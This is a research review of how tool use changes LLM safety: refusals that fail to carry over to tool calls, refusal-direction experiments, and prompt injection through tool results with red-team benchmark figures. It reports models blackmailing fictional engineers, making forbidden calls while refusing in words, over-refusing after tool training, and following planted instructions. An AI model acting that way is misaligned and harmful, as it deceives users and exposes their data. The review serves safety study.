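In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) trained similar search agents but rewarded safety as well as accuracy. Their results for Qwen2.5-7B separate the effect of having a search tool from the effect of being trained to use it.

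| Version of the model | Harmful replies, mixed requests | Harmful replies, StrongREJECT | Harmful replies, jailbreak prompts | Correct answers, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search tool | 16.2% | 14.3% | 81.7% | 39.2% |
| Search tool, no extra training | 29.1% | 27.3% | 83.9% | 45.5% |
| Trained for accuracy with PPO | 32.4% | 36.3% | 87.3% | 54.9% |
| Trained for accuracy with GRPO | 23.0% | 20.0% | 78.8% | 54.7% |
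| Trained for accuracy and safety with PPO | 2.2% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 54.9% |
| Trained for accuracy and safety with GRPO | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 53.7% |

StrongREJECT is a public set of harmful instructions, and TriviaQA is a set of factual questions. On the two sets of plain requests, access to search did more harm than the training that followed. Training for accuracy with PPO made the model somewhat less safe, while the same training with GRPO made it safer than the untrained agent. Yang and colleagues found instead that GRPO did more damage than PPO. But Zhan and colleagues didn't force an early search, and gave GRPO a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model. The choice of algorithm therefore doesn't reliably predict whether training will weaken a model's safety.

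The last two rows show how much safety examples can help. Zhan and colleagues mixed about 12,000 harmful instructions into roughly 79,000 ordinary questions. For harmful instructions, they rewarded replies that were safe and still offered something useful, and they scored each search query as well as the final answer. Without the query scores, the PPO model's rate of harmful replies to the mixed requests was 8.9 percent, up from 2.2 percent with them. Blocking unsafe queries or removing unsafe documents without retraining barely helped.

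The harmful training instructions came from the same collection as the jailbreak prompts in the test, so the fall to 1.9 percent is weak evidence that the method works on unfamiliar jailbreaks. The method also worked less well on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which still gave harmful replies to 48.9 percent of those prompts.

In some settings, safety seems to survive without any safety examples. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, tested Qwen2.5 models that had undergone reinforcement learning on mathematics or coding problems with checkable answers. On five sets of harmful prompts, the models stayed as safe as before or became safer. Cho and colleagues also worked out when this should happen. A model can answer a prompt in several ways, and training gives each way a weight that grows with its success rate. The resulting change in safety is

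change in safety = covariance of safety and weight / average weight

Suppose a model uses two ways of answering equally often. One is safe 60 percent of the time and the other is always safe, so 80 percent of the model's answers are safe. If training makes the less safe way three times as likely as the other, that share falls to (3 × 60 + 100) / 4 = 70 percent. If both ways are equally safe, training can favour either one without changing the share of safe answers.

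The condition is plausible for mathematics, because solving an equation probably has little to do with how a model handles a harmful request. It is less plausible for search, where the habit that training rewards also makes queries more harmful. The formula also treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all prompts, so a habit learned on harmless questions can carry over to harmful ones.

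Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, did study models that use tools, and found that most of their safety lasted. The test, ToolEmu, has 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky, such as increasing a patient's medication without saying by how much. Plaut trained four open models first to act safely and then to be more helpful, and measured how much of the safety gain survived:

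persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

The average was 84 percent. One likely reason for the difference from Hahm and colleagues' results is that Plaut's safety training already involved tools, so both stages took place in the same setting. Another possible reason, which Plaut could not rule out, is that the helpfulness training was ineffective. A model that asks for a missing dose is also being careful, which is different from resisting an attacker.

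Tool training can also make a model refuse too much. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), widely used tool-use data contains stock refusal phrases. Training on it cut a small model's score on part of a standard function-calling benchmark from 88.0 to 31.4, even though the model looked perfect on every test drawn from the training domain. Deliberate safety training can cause a similar problem. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on AgentAlign, a set of agent safety examples, cut the model's success rate on multi-turn tool tasks from 64 to 17 percent. AgentAlign includes harmless tool tasks as well as refusals, according to *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), so including both doesn't guarantee a good balance.

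### From small open models to commercial ones

Most of these experiments start with a finished open model of 3 to 32 billion parameters and add tool training without safety examples. Commercial developers mix safety data into their training, so these experiments are a poor guide to how large the losses would be in a new version of GPT or Claude. Hahm and colleagues showed that commercial models can be affected, using GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-flash. But they added the agent training after the developers had finished, as a customer might, so their results don't show what happens when a developer trains tool use and safety together.

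Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers in tests where they worked autonomously with tools and faced no attacker. The researchers considered whether other training had encouraged the behaviour or whether the safety training had gaps, and concluded that gaps were largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training had consisted of chat without tool calls. On this account, the models misbehaved largely because their safety training had never properly covered tool use, rather than because tool training had eroded their safety.

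Part of their evidence is that models which were better aligned at the start of reinforcement learning stayed better aligned throughout. But that experiment used training tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it doesn't show whether the difference would have lasted through long training on coding or search, where models are rewarded for success.

One of Anthropic's remedies was to add tool descriptions and more varied system messages to existing safety conversations, leaving the users' requests unchanged. Although the model never needed the tools, it improved faster on blackmail-type tests. Kutasov and colleagues call the reduction in misbehaviour substantial, while Anthropic's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*, calls the improvement small but significant. The result suggests that safety training without tools may not fully protect a model that uses them, in commercial models as well as the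 small open ones.

The experiments on open models suggest that fine-tuning on function calls alone would have weakened refusals in OpenAI's June 2023 models. The jailbreak tests showed no such loss, possibly because OpenAI also included refusal training. But those tests didn't involve tools, and chat refusals can be a poor guide to tool use. The trained search models kept their refusal scores on plain requests, but their queries became easier to turn towards harm. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes models that issue a tool call and then decline the request in words.

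## Whether refusals learned in chat carry over to tool calls

Refusals learned in chat only partly carry over to tool calls. A model given tools, with its weights unchanged, often attempts harmful actions that it would refuse to help with in chat. The gap varies widely between models, and three recent commercial models made no harmful calls in one test. Still, a high refusal rate in chat does not by itself show that a model will be safe with tools.

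*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked Google's open model Gemma-3-27B to retrieve a patient's full record quietly, without submitting an access request. Gemma replied that it could not do so and cited privacy and ethical guidelines. Anyone who read only the reply would have counted it as a refusal, but in the same turn Gemma called the record-retrieval tool with the setting for protected health information switched on.

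### Refusing in words while making the call

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured how often this happens in GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.1 Fast, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model played an assistant in a regulated field, such as finance, law or pharmaceuticals, with four or five simulated tools. The user asked for something the assistant's role did not allow, sometimes plainly and sometimes with a known type of jailbreak. The system message was neutral, told the model to check that an action was authorised before calling a tool, or urged it to call tools first and use them all. The experiment produced 17,420 usable conversations, including 3,887 with legitimate requests as a control.

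Software checked every tool call against fixed rules and flagged the forbidden ones. It also searched the model's final reply for refusal phrases and for personal details that the researchers had planted in the data. A reply counted as a refusal only if it contained a refusal phrase and none of those details. The measure of interest is

share of refusals that actions contradict = conversations with both a text refusal and a forbidden call / all conversations with a text refusal

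Under the system message that encouraged tool use, the share was 79.3 percent (211 of 266) for GPT-5.2, 7.2 percent for Claude, and between 34 and 53 percent for the other four models. Under the system message that asked for an authorisation check, it ranged from 1.0 percent for Claude to 31.3 percent for DeepSeek.

The 79.3 percent applies only to the conversations in which GPT-5.2 refused in words, about a third of its roughly 750 under that system message. Worse, in 54 percent of the 750, it both made a forbidden call and revealed planted personal details in its reply.

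*Lumen-bench* (2026) likewise finds that most harmful calls come without any refusal. Of the 16,822 cases in which a model made a substantive tool call in response to a harmful request, a judge classified 86 percent as plain compliance and 8.6 percent as a harmful action paired with a refusal or ethical objection. The share paired with a refusal or objection was 50 percent for Llama-4-Scout and 1 percent for GPT-4.1. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 made no harmful calls at all. This is encouraging, although a model can also avoid harmful calls by being bad at using tools.

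Cartagena and Teixeira scored the last reply, after all the tool calls had finished, so a model could have looked up a record, seen what it contained and then declined to share it. If the tool only reads data, the user still gets nothing, but if it sends money or deletes files, the refusal comes too late. *Before Retrieval Begins* rules this explanation out by counting refusals in the same turn as the call, before the model has seen any result. Across seven small open models, 33.6 percent of harmful calls came with such a refusal, ranging from zero for Mistral-7B to 47 percent for Mistral-Nemo-12B.

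The developer's instructions strongly affected whether models made any forbidden calls. The table shows the share of Cartagena and Teixeira's forbidden-request conversations in which the model made no forbidden call.

| Model | Neutral | Authorisation check | Tool use encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
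| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

DeepSeek did better when the system message encouraged tool use because, for unknown reasons, it made about half as many calls. Claude's lead is also largely due to making few calls. Under the neutral message, it called no tool in 74 percent of conversations. Among conversations with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11 to 24 percent of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's advantage is mainly tool avoidance. That may be too harsh, since calling no tool is the right response to a forbidden request, and excluding conversations without calls removes most of Claude's successes. Distinguishing caution from a general reluctance to use tools would require knowing how often each model finished legitimate tasks, but the study used its control conversations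 only to count false alarms.

Wu, Gao and colleagues found in 2024 that models were less safe when callers could force them to call a tool.

### The same request with and without tools

Every conversation in *Mind the GAP* offered the model tools, so the study can't show what the same model would have done in plain chat. Gupta and colleagues made that comparison with 2,304 prompts in matched sets of three. Each set presents one request in plain chat, with tools, and with tools plus jailbreak-style pressure. Half of the sets are harmful, which gives 384 harmful requests per model. The team tested five open models and used 20 fixed rules to identify unsafe calls, such as a call that asks for protected data or leaves a required authorisation blank. Their main measure is

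share of refusals that fail to carry over = requests the model refused in chat but met with an unsafe call when it had tools / all requests it refused in chat

Qwen3-14B, for example, refused 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat (75.3 percent). When it had tools and the user applied no special pressure, it made unsafe calls on about 150 of those 289 (51.9 percent).

We can also use the published rates to compare how often a model made unsafe calls on requests it had refused in chat and on those it had not. Qwen made unsafe calls on 209 of the harmful requests, or 54.4 percent. If it had refused 150 of these in chat, the other 59 came from the 95 requests it had not refused, a rate of 62 percent. The last column of the table gives the results of the same calculation for all five models.

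| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe calls on requests it had refused | Unsafe calls on the other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Chat refusals carried over to tool calls to some extent. All five models were less likely to make an unsafe call on a request they had refused in chat, and Llama was half as likely. But the overall refusal rate is a poor way to compare models. Qwen and Llama refused almost the same share of requests in chat, yet Qwen made unsafe calls on requests it had refused more than twice as often. Command-R's low rates are also weak evidence of safety. It called a tool on only 11 percent of harmful requests, but all of those calls were unsafe, and it called tools on only 40 percent of harmless requests, compared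 with 83 percent for Llama.

*Before Retrieval Begins* also found that harmful intent in a request affects whether models call a tool. Each model received a web address and a tool for fetching the page. When the user asked for a summary of the page, the seven open models called the tool 95 to 100 percent of the time. When the user wanted to use the same page for something harmful, the rate ranged from 8 percent for Mistral-7B to 90 percent for Mistral-Nemo. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 fetched the page for 21 to 44 percent of harmful requests. Replacing the harmful operation the user requested with a neutral one changed the call rate by 19 percentage points on average, while replacing the topic changed it by 8.

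Withholding the call did not always prevent harm. Mistral-7B rarely fetched the page, but in 64.5 percent of the cases where it made no call, it wrote a harmful answer from its own knowledge. It would have ranked as the safest of the seven models on tool calls alone.

In Gupta and colleagues' tests, safety reminders in the system message reduced the share of chat refusals that failed to carry over to tool calls from 63 to 39 percent for Qwen, from 37 to 11 for Llama and from 25 to 3 for Gemma. For Mistral, the share fell only from 25 to 23 percent. Jailbreak-style pressure raised the share for Qwen and Mistral but not for the other three models, so most of the gap between chat and tool calls existed without pressure from the user.

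### Whether the tools or the wording cause the gap

Gupta and colleagues' chat prompts don't mention tools, while the prompts given with tools also tell the model to use a specific one. A model might respond to that instruction rather than to the tool itself, and the team acknowledges that it can't separate the two effects.

In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of describing the model as an agent, showing it tools and telling it to use them. They took harmful requests from AgentHarm, a public benchmark, and kept the wording the same while changing one condition at a time. They began with plain chat, then added a system message that described the model as an agent but offered no tools. Next they made the tools visible but told the model to answer in ordinary prose. Finally, they told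 it to use the tools. The table gives refusal rates.

| Model | Plain chat | Agent message, no tools | Tools visible, prose requested | Tool use requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97% | 99% | 74% | 54% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 97% | 73% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 96% | 40% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89% | 97% | 64% | 61% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 73% | 81% | 54% | 45% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 94% | 94% | 85% | 78% |
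| Gemma-4-31B | 95% | 92% | 79% | 67% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 98% | 83% | 79% |

The agent message alone made little difference, but refusals fell in all eight models once the tools were visible. This step accounted for 35 to 88 percent of the total fall, and for 23 to 62 percent in a variant whose system message did not tell the model to issue tool calls.

The researchers measured refusals differently with and without tools, which weakens the comparison. A judge model decided whether a reply was a refusal when there were no tools, but with tools, the test was whether the model had called one of the functions that the harmful task required. Some of the fall in refusals could therefore come from the change in measurement. However, a model that failed to make the call for any other reason would also have counted as refusing, which would make the fall look smaller than it was.

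Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, avoided this problem by judging the final written answer both with and without tools. They gave 11 image-reading models harmful questions, each with a picture. The tools let the models zoom in, read text, label objects and run code. Refusal failures were more frequent with tools for every model on all three benchmarks. The average rate rose from 22.1 to 26.3 percent for the five proprietary models, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and from 40.7 to 47.7 percent for the six open ones.

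Takehi and colleagues also tested the objection about wording by running the proprietary models with long and short instructions. Tools raised the failure rate by 4.2 points with the long instructions and 3.8 points with the short ones. Instruction length changed the failure rate by at most 0.5 points. The increases from tools are much smaller than the gaps for tool calls, but here the tools only helped the model examine a picture, and the harmful content was in the text it wrote afterwards.

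The comparison most like an API update tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash with and without its built-in Agentic Vision feature. Refusal failures rose from 33.1 to 48.2 percent with the feature on. A customer who checked the model's refusals with the feature off and then turned it on would have had a noticeably less safe system.

The effect can occur without a malicious user. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave two open models the same prompts with and without a transfer tool, and told them never to transfer more than $1,000 at a time or split a payment to get round the limit. Llama 3.1 gave no advice that broke the rules when it had no tool, but with the tool it broke or tried to break them in 63 percent of ordinary requests and 85 percent of requests that described the transfer as an internal adjustment. With the tool,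 Mistral 7B never did so on ordinary requests but did on 76 percent of the internal adjustments. According to the abstract, both models complied perfectly without tools, but in the paper's results Mistral gave rule-breaking advice in up to 18 percent of cases for some types of request.

Takehi and colleagues suggest that tool results make the original request less prominent. The content of the results seems to matter little, because a fake zoom tool that returned the original picture produced almost the same failure rate as a real one (34.2 against 34.0 percent). Failures were more common after more tool calls, but this is weak evidence that the calls cause failures, since a model that refuses immediately has no reason to call a tool. Repeating the user's question and picture before the final answer reduced failures by 7.6 percent. However, this procedure also discarded the model's first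 answer and made it try again without tools, which may explain some of the improvement.

### What happens to the refusal direction

Researchers have looked inside open models for the cause. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in chat models depends heavily on a single pattern of activations, now known as the refusal direction. Gupta and colleagues calculated it for each of their models from plain chat prompts:

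refusal direction = average activations on harmful requests − average activations on harmless requests

The refusal signal is a single number that measures how far a new prompt's activations point in this direction. The team measured it just before the model began its reply. In four of the five models, all but Llama, the signal for harmful requests was weaker when tools were present. In all five, when a prompt that led to an unsafe call was compared with one that didn't, the first had the weaker signal 76 to 86 percent of the time.

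If the weaker signal caused the unsafe calls, restoring it should prevent them. The team reran the prompts with tools and reset the signal to its value in the matching chat prompt. This stopped 13 percent of unsafe calls in Llama, 20 percent in Mistral, 24 percent in Qwen and 34 percent in Command-R. It stopped 90 percent in Gemma, which had made few unsafe calls before the change. In most of these cases the model made no call. When the models still called a tool, 80 to 96 percent of the calls were unsafe. The signal therefore seems to influence whether a model calls a tool much more than whether the call is safe.

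Rodríguez and colleagues' results may explain why the repair was only partial. Models with tools still detected that a request was harmful, but refused only when the signal of harm was much stronger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a request produces a signal of 8 in chat and the model refuses anything above 5. With tools, the signal drops to 6 and the threshold rises to 9. Even if the signal were restored to 8, the model would not refuse. In the actual results, the difference in refusal rates was largest for requests with the weakest signals. For the weakest third, refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than in chat at similar signal strengths.

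The two teams disagree about the drop in the signal itself. Rodríguez and colleagues calculated their "harm direction" the same way Gupta and colleagues calculated the refusal direction. They also found that tools shifted activations along it, but no more than along random directions. The weakening that Gupta and colleagues measured may therefore be part of a general change in activations when a prompt includes tools. Rodríguez and colleagues also found that the neurons contributing to the harm signal in chat and in tool calls only partly overlap, so a correction calculated from chat might miss some of what matters for tool calls.

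The direction also probably does not control refusal in every model. When Gupta and colleagues removed it, chat refusals fell in Command-R, Mistral and Llama, as expected, but rose from 78 to 94 percent in Qwen and from 66 to 100 percent in Gemma. In those two models, the direction may track harmfulness without producing refusals. Llama's results also call for caution because its rate of unsafe calls was 29 percent in the main test but 61 percent in the experiment that restored the signal.

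In Mistral and Llama, strengthening the signal beyond its chat level enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87 to 90 percent of harmless ones. A mild adjustment in Mistral cut unsafe calls from 27 to 17 percent of harmful requests without reducing harmless tool use. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, strengthening a similar direction cut harmful calls by 71 points in Mistral-Nemo but raised them by 12 in Qwen2.5-7B, so a setting that works for one model may not work for another.

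### Invented tools and fixed rules

Much of this evidence comes from simulated tools. Cartagena and Teixeira's tools returned data without checking logins or permissions, and Gupta and colleagues recorded calls without running them. In the patient record example, the user never gave a patient number, and Gemma filled in "12345". A real hospital system would probably have returned an error. The tests measure what models attempt, and real systems would stop some of those attempts.

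Some models may even rely on access controls to block requests they should refuse. In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's examples, Claude identified the request as an attempt at manipulation in its written reasoning, then concluded that the tools' access controls would decide whether the user had permission. It then requested four secret credentials. Working access controls would have made this poor decision harmless, but it would have exposed the credentials in a system that relied on the model to refuse.

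Cartagena and Teixeira also tested what happens when software blocks forbidden calls. The models attempted them about as often as before, although the test could have missed a change smaller than 10 to 13 points. But under the neutral system message, the share of conversations in which personal data reached the user fell by 6 to 31 points, depending on the model.

Fixed rules treat every model alike, but they can be crude. In four of six fields, Cartagena and Teixeira's rules counted any call to a data-access tool as forbidden, whatever data the model requested. Their rules flagged 3.8 percent of legitimate control conversations overall and 14.2 percent of DeepSeek's. Gupta and colleagues' rules flagged 1.4 to 3.4 percent of harmless runs, depending on the model. Errors of this size can't explain Qwen's 52 percent failure rate, but they could explain most of the 3 percent failure rate that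 remained for Gemma after a safety reminder. Rules that examine one call at a time also miss harm from a series of individually harmless calls.

The search for refusal phrases seems reliable enough. Its results matched a judge model's 97 percent of the time, and nearly all the mismatches were refusals that the search missed.

### Training refusals that cover tool calls

Training on tool use can weaken refusals, as the previous section described, but safety training in plain text can also improve tool calls, according to a small trial in *Before Retrieval Begins*. The paper trained seven models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with ordinary answers. None of the examples included a tool call. It then tested the models on different requests with the page-fetching tool available.

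The training reduced harmful calls in three models, which all still made at least 95 percent of harmless calls. Harmful calls fell from 70 to 51 percent of requests for Llama-3.1-8B, from 85 to 30 percent for Hermes-3 and from 90 to 28 percent for Mistral-Nemo. The other four models became less useful. Llama-3.2-3B's harmless calls fell from 100 to 81 percent, Granite and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool for harmless requests, and Qwen produced garbled, repetitive calls. Each model had only one training run, with the same recipe, so a gentler version might have done less damage. The trial does show that text refusals and tool calls are not wholly separate.

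Another approach is to train models to decide whether to act. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes models that learn to carry out harmless requests, refuse malicious ones and, as a third option, ask for the user's approval before a sensitive action such as deleting a directory. The trained models kept reasonably high scores on standard function-calling tests. *Beyond Task Completion* describes later methods that score the choice of tool, its arguments and the written reply separately, so that a polite refusal can't make up for a harmful call.

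Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that no refusal training can make actions safe. In their view, text is harmful because of what it contains, but an action is harmful if it exceeds the authority the user has granted, and the text the model sees doesn't show what that authority is. A request for a patient's record may be routine from the patient's doctor but a serious breach from anyone else. They recommend giving each agent only the permissions it needs and enforcing those limits outside the model.

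They are right about requests that look the same whoever sends them. But many of the requests in these experiments were clearly improper, such as the one for a patient's record without an access request, and the models refused many of them in chat. Training can help a model apply that judgment to its tool calls, but requests whose wording doesn't show that they are improper need permission checks.

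## Whether tool results let attackers in

Attackers can use tool results to redirect a model, although this has become much harder. The newest Claude and GPT models resist nearly all the known attacks that testers replay against them. But in tests of coding agents, an attacker trained on the test tasks still succeeded at least once on nearly every task. Companies are also connecting models to more tools, so the total risk can grow even as each attack becomes less likely to work.

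### How a stranger's text becomes an instruction

A stranger can try to attack an email assistant by sending its user a message with a hidden instruction, such as one to send the user's private correspondence elsewhere. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the model makes a tool call and the software returns the messages, including the stranger's. If the model follows the hidden instruction, it writes a second tool call in the correct format, and the software carries it out as if the user had asked for it. The user may see only an ordinary summary.

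The attack is possible because the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the emails as one stream of text. Providers mark where each part came from and train the model to give tool results less authority. This training only makes the model less likely to follow instructions in an email, and nothing in the model's design prevents an email from influencing its next action. The model can't ignore the emails, since it has to read them to summarise them, and some contain requests that the user wants it to handle, such as a colleague's request for a meeting.

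An attacker doesn't have to choose a victim because, as Anthropic points out in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, they can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every assistant that summarises one. The company considers any agent exposed if it can both read private data and act for the user.

OpenAI's June 2023 advice to rely on trusted tools and user confirmation only partly covers attacks through tool results, because a trustworthy mail service will still deliver a hostile message.

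Confirmation is more useful, and OpenAI now gives its agents a policy that lists when they must stop and ask for it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the policy cut unauthorised transactions in simulated workplaces from 38.0 to 7.4 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 6.8 to 4.3 percent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. It did not reduce Astra's data leaks, which occurred in 4.3 percent of cases without the policy and 4.5 percent with it. The tests used traps such as ambiguous instructions and complex permissions, so they measure carelessness more than resistance to an attacker. Because the policy is text that the model reads, an attacker who can redirect the model may also be able to make it skip confirmation. A confirmation step in the developer's own code avoids this problem because the model doesn't control it.

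### How testers measure the risk

In a typical test, the tester gives the agent a legitimate task, plants an instruction in something the agent will read, and checks whether the agent follows that instruction. A full result would also show whether the agent finished the legitimate task, but Anthropic's tables on prompt injection give only the attack success rate.

The results depend heavily on whether the attacker is fixed, replaying a stored set of attacks, or adaptive, changing its approach in response to what the model does. Anthropic warns that fixed sets can create a false sense of security, and Mitra's replayed attacks on the Gemma models illustrated the same problem.

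Testers also count successes in two ways. The attempt-level rate is the share of all attempts that succeed, and the scenario-level rate is the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. If an attacker makes 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios and succeeds once in each, the attempt-level rate is 0.5 percent but the scenario-level rate is 100 percent. The attempt-level rate is more useful to someone who expects a single hostile email, and the scenario-level rate to someone who expects an attacker to keep trying.

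The security firm Gray Swan built the most widely shared test with model developers and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute. Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people write prompt injections against leading models. For the test, it removed duplicate entries and kept those that worked on many models. The version Anthropic used in September 2026 has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, covering coding, general tool use, and computer use, in which the model operates a screen as a person would. The attacks are designed to cause irreversible harm, such as stealing or destroying data, compromising a system or sending money.

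### Results for Claude, GPT and Gemini

The table gives the estimated chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts, averaged over the scenarios. Anthropic published the Claude and Gemini figures, and OpenAI published its own.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
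| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 27.0% |

Both companies' newer models did much better than their predecessors. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the strongest model from another company in Anthropic's comparison, which predates Astra's release by two days. Most of the others had rates between 24 and 53 percent. Anthropic announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

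Small differences between companies in this table mean little because the tests differed. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks, six more than Anthropic, and tested a version of Astra with safeguards on. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their defences against prompt injection but with their ordinary blocking classifiers, which are filters for dangerous requests. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested the public versions of other companies' models, with whatever safeguards they include. The 0.7-point gap between Astra and Gemini is therefore too small to rank them, but Astra's improvement on Sol is large.

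OpenAI's own tests show an even larger improvement. In these tests, the company's automated attacker, GPT-Red, plants instructions in material that the agent reads. The attack success rate fell from 3.77 percent for Sol to 0.21 percent for Astra. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 would have fallen from about 44 to 3 percent. On Gray Swan's attacks, it fell from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. One likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, so Astra has had more training against that attacker than against the competition entries.

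Another OpenAI test gave the models a browsing task with a simulated message board, where planted messages encouraged improper actions such as disclosing private information. Sol engaged with the board in 84 percent of runs and followed the instructions in 52 percent. Astra engaged with it in 27 percent and never followed them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this kind of behaviour, so Sol's 52 percent does not estimate how often it would happen in ordinary use.

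### Scores that changed with the test

In July 2026, Anthropic introduced Opus 5 as an upgrade to Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the Gray Swan results from that time. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 5.5 percent of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.8 percent against Fable 5 and 2.0 percent against Opus 5. By September, the figures had risen to 6.5 percent for Fable 5 and 4.8 percent for Opus 5.

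These increases do not show that the models got worse, because Gray Swan's test had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic had for the first time required outside testers to leave its blocking classifiers on. On the September test, Fable 5.1's rate was almost four-fifths lower than Opus 5's. Comparing Opus 5's 2.0 percent in July with Fable 5.1's 1.0 percent in September would make the reduction look like only half.

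New models also have an advantage on this test. Attacks from the competitions tend to work best on the models they were written to break, so Anthropic reports results only for models that were not targets and dropped some older ones from the comparison. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that nobody wrote these attacks for Fable 5.1. Its 1.0 percent measures how well old attacks transfer to a new model, and a competition aimed at Fable 5.1 would probably find more attacks that work.

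A change to Anthropic's API also caused some robustness tests to be mislabelled. Claude models can reason at length before they act, a feature called thinking, and Anthropic turned it on by default for its latest models. Gray Swan's tests had left the setting blank, so runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier system cards had used it. The September card corrects the error, and its figures are not comparable with the earlier ones that carried that label.

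OpenAI has retired two older prompt-injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", because recent models score too high for the tests to be informative. The weakness OpenAI warned about in 2023 is close to solved by the standards of those tests, but newer attackers still succeed.

### A stronger attacker and a weaker substitute

Anthropic also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, to test its models as coding agents. Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 scenarios using earlier Claude models, then runs it on newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts per scenario. For the September card, Gray Swan also trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded with thinking switched on. Probes are extra filters that check tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them.

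| Model | Older attacker | Older attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from under 3 percent with the older attacker to over 90 percent with the stronger one, in the same scenarios. Opus 5's ranking relative to the Fable models also reversed. A developer testing with the older attacker would have concluded that moving from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1 made coding agents easier to redirect, while testing with the stronger attacker would have led to the opposite conclusion.

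Anthropic describes this threat model as highly permissive. The attacker practises on the same scenarios used in the test and gets 200 attempts at each, while a real attacker usually doesn't know the victim's setup and risks detection with every attempt. That is a good reason not to read 57 percent as a forecast. However, Gray Swan trained the older attacker on earlier Claude models, and an attacker with time to practise on a current model could do better.

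Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 were on requests handled by an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic uses a classifier that sends Opus 4.8 any request to Fable 5.1 that it flags as dangerous cybersecurity work. In the test with the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 handled about 64 percent of requests, and Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826. All the successful attacks in that test were on requests that Opus 4.8 handled, so attacks must have succeeded on nearly nine in ten of those.

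Anthropic built the classifier to stop users from misusing the model, but it also sent innocent users' tasks to a model that strangers could redirect more easily. An update can therefore reduce robustness to one kind of attacker while improving it against another, even when the new model's own weights are more robust than the old one's. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. The perfect record on direct requests is less conclusive than it looks because the classifier had already removed the most dangerous-looking requests, which may have contained the most effective attacks.

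Passing requests to Opus 4.8 did not measurably increase the success rate of attacks on the Gray Swan benchmark. Attacks succeeded in 1 of 1,653 runs that went to another model and in 4 of 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled. Shade may have exposed the weakness because it had trained against older Claude models, whereas the benchmark replays attacks that people wrote for models from a range of companies.

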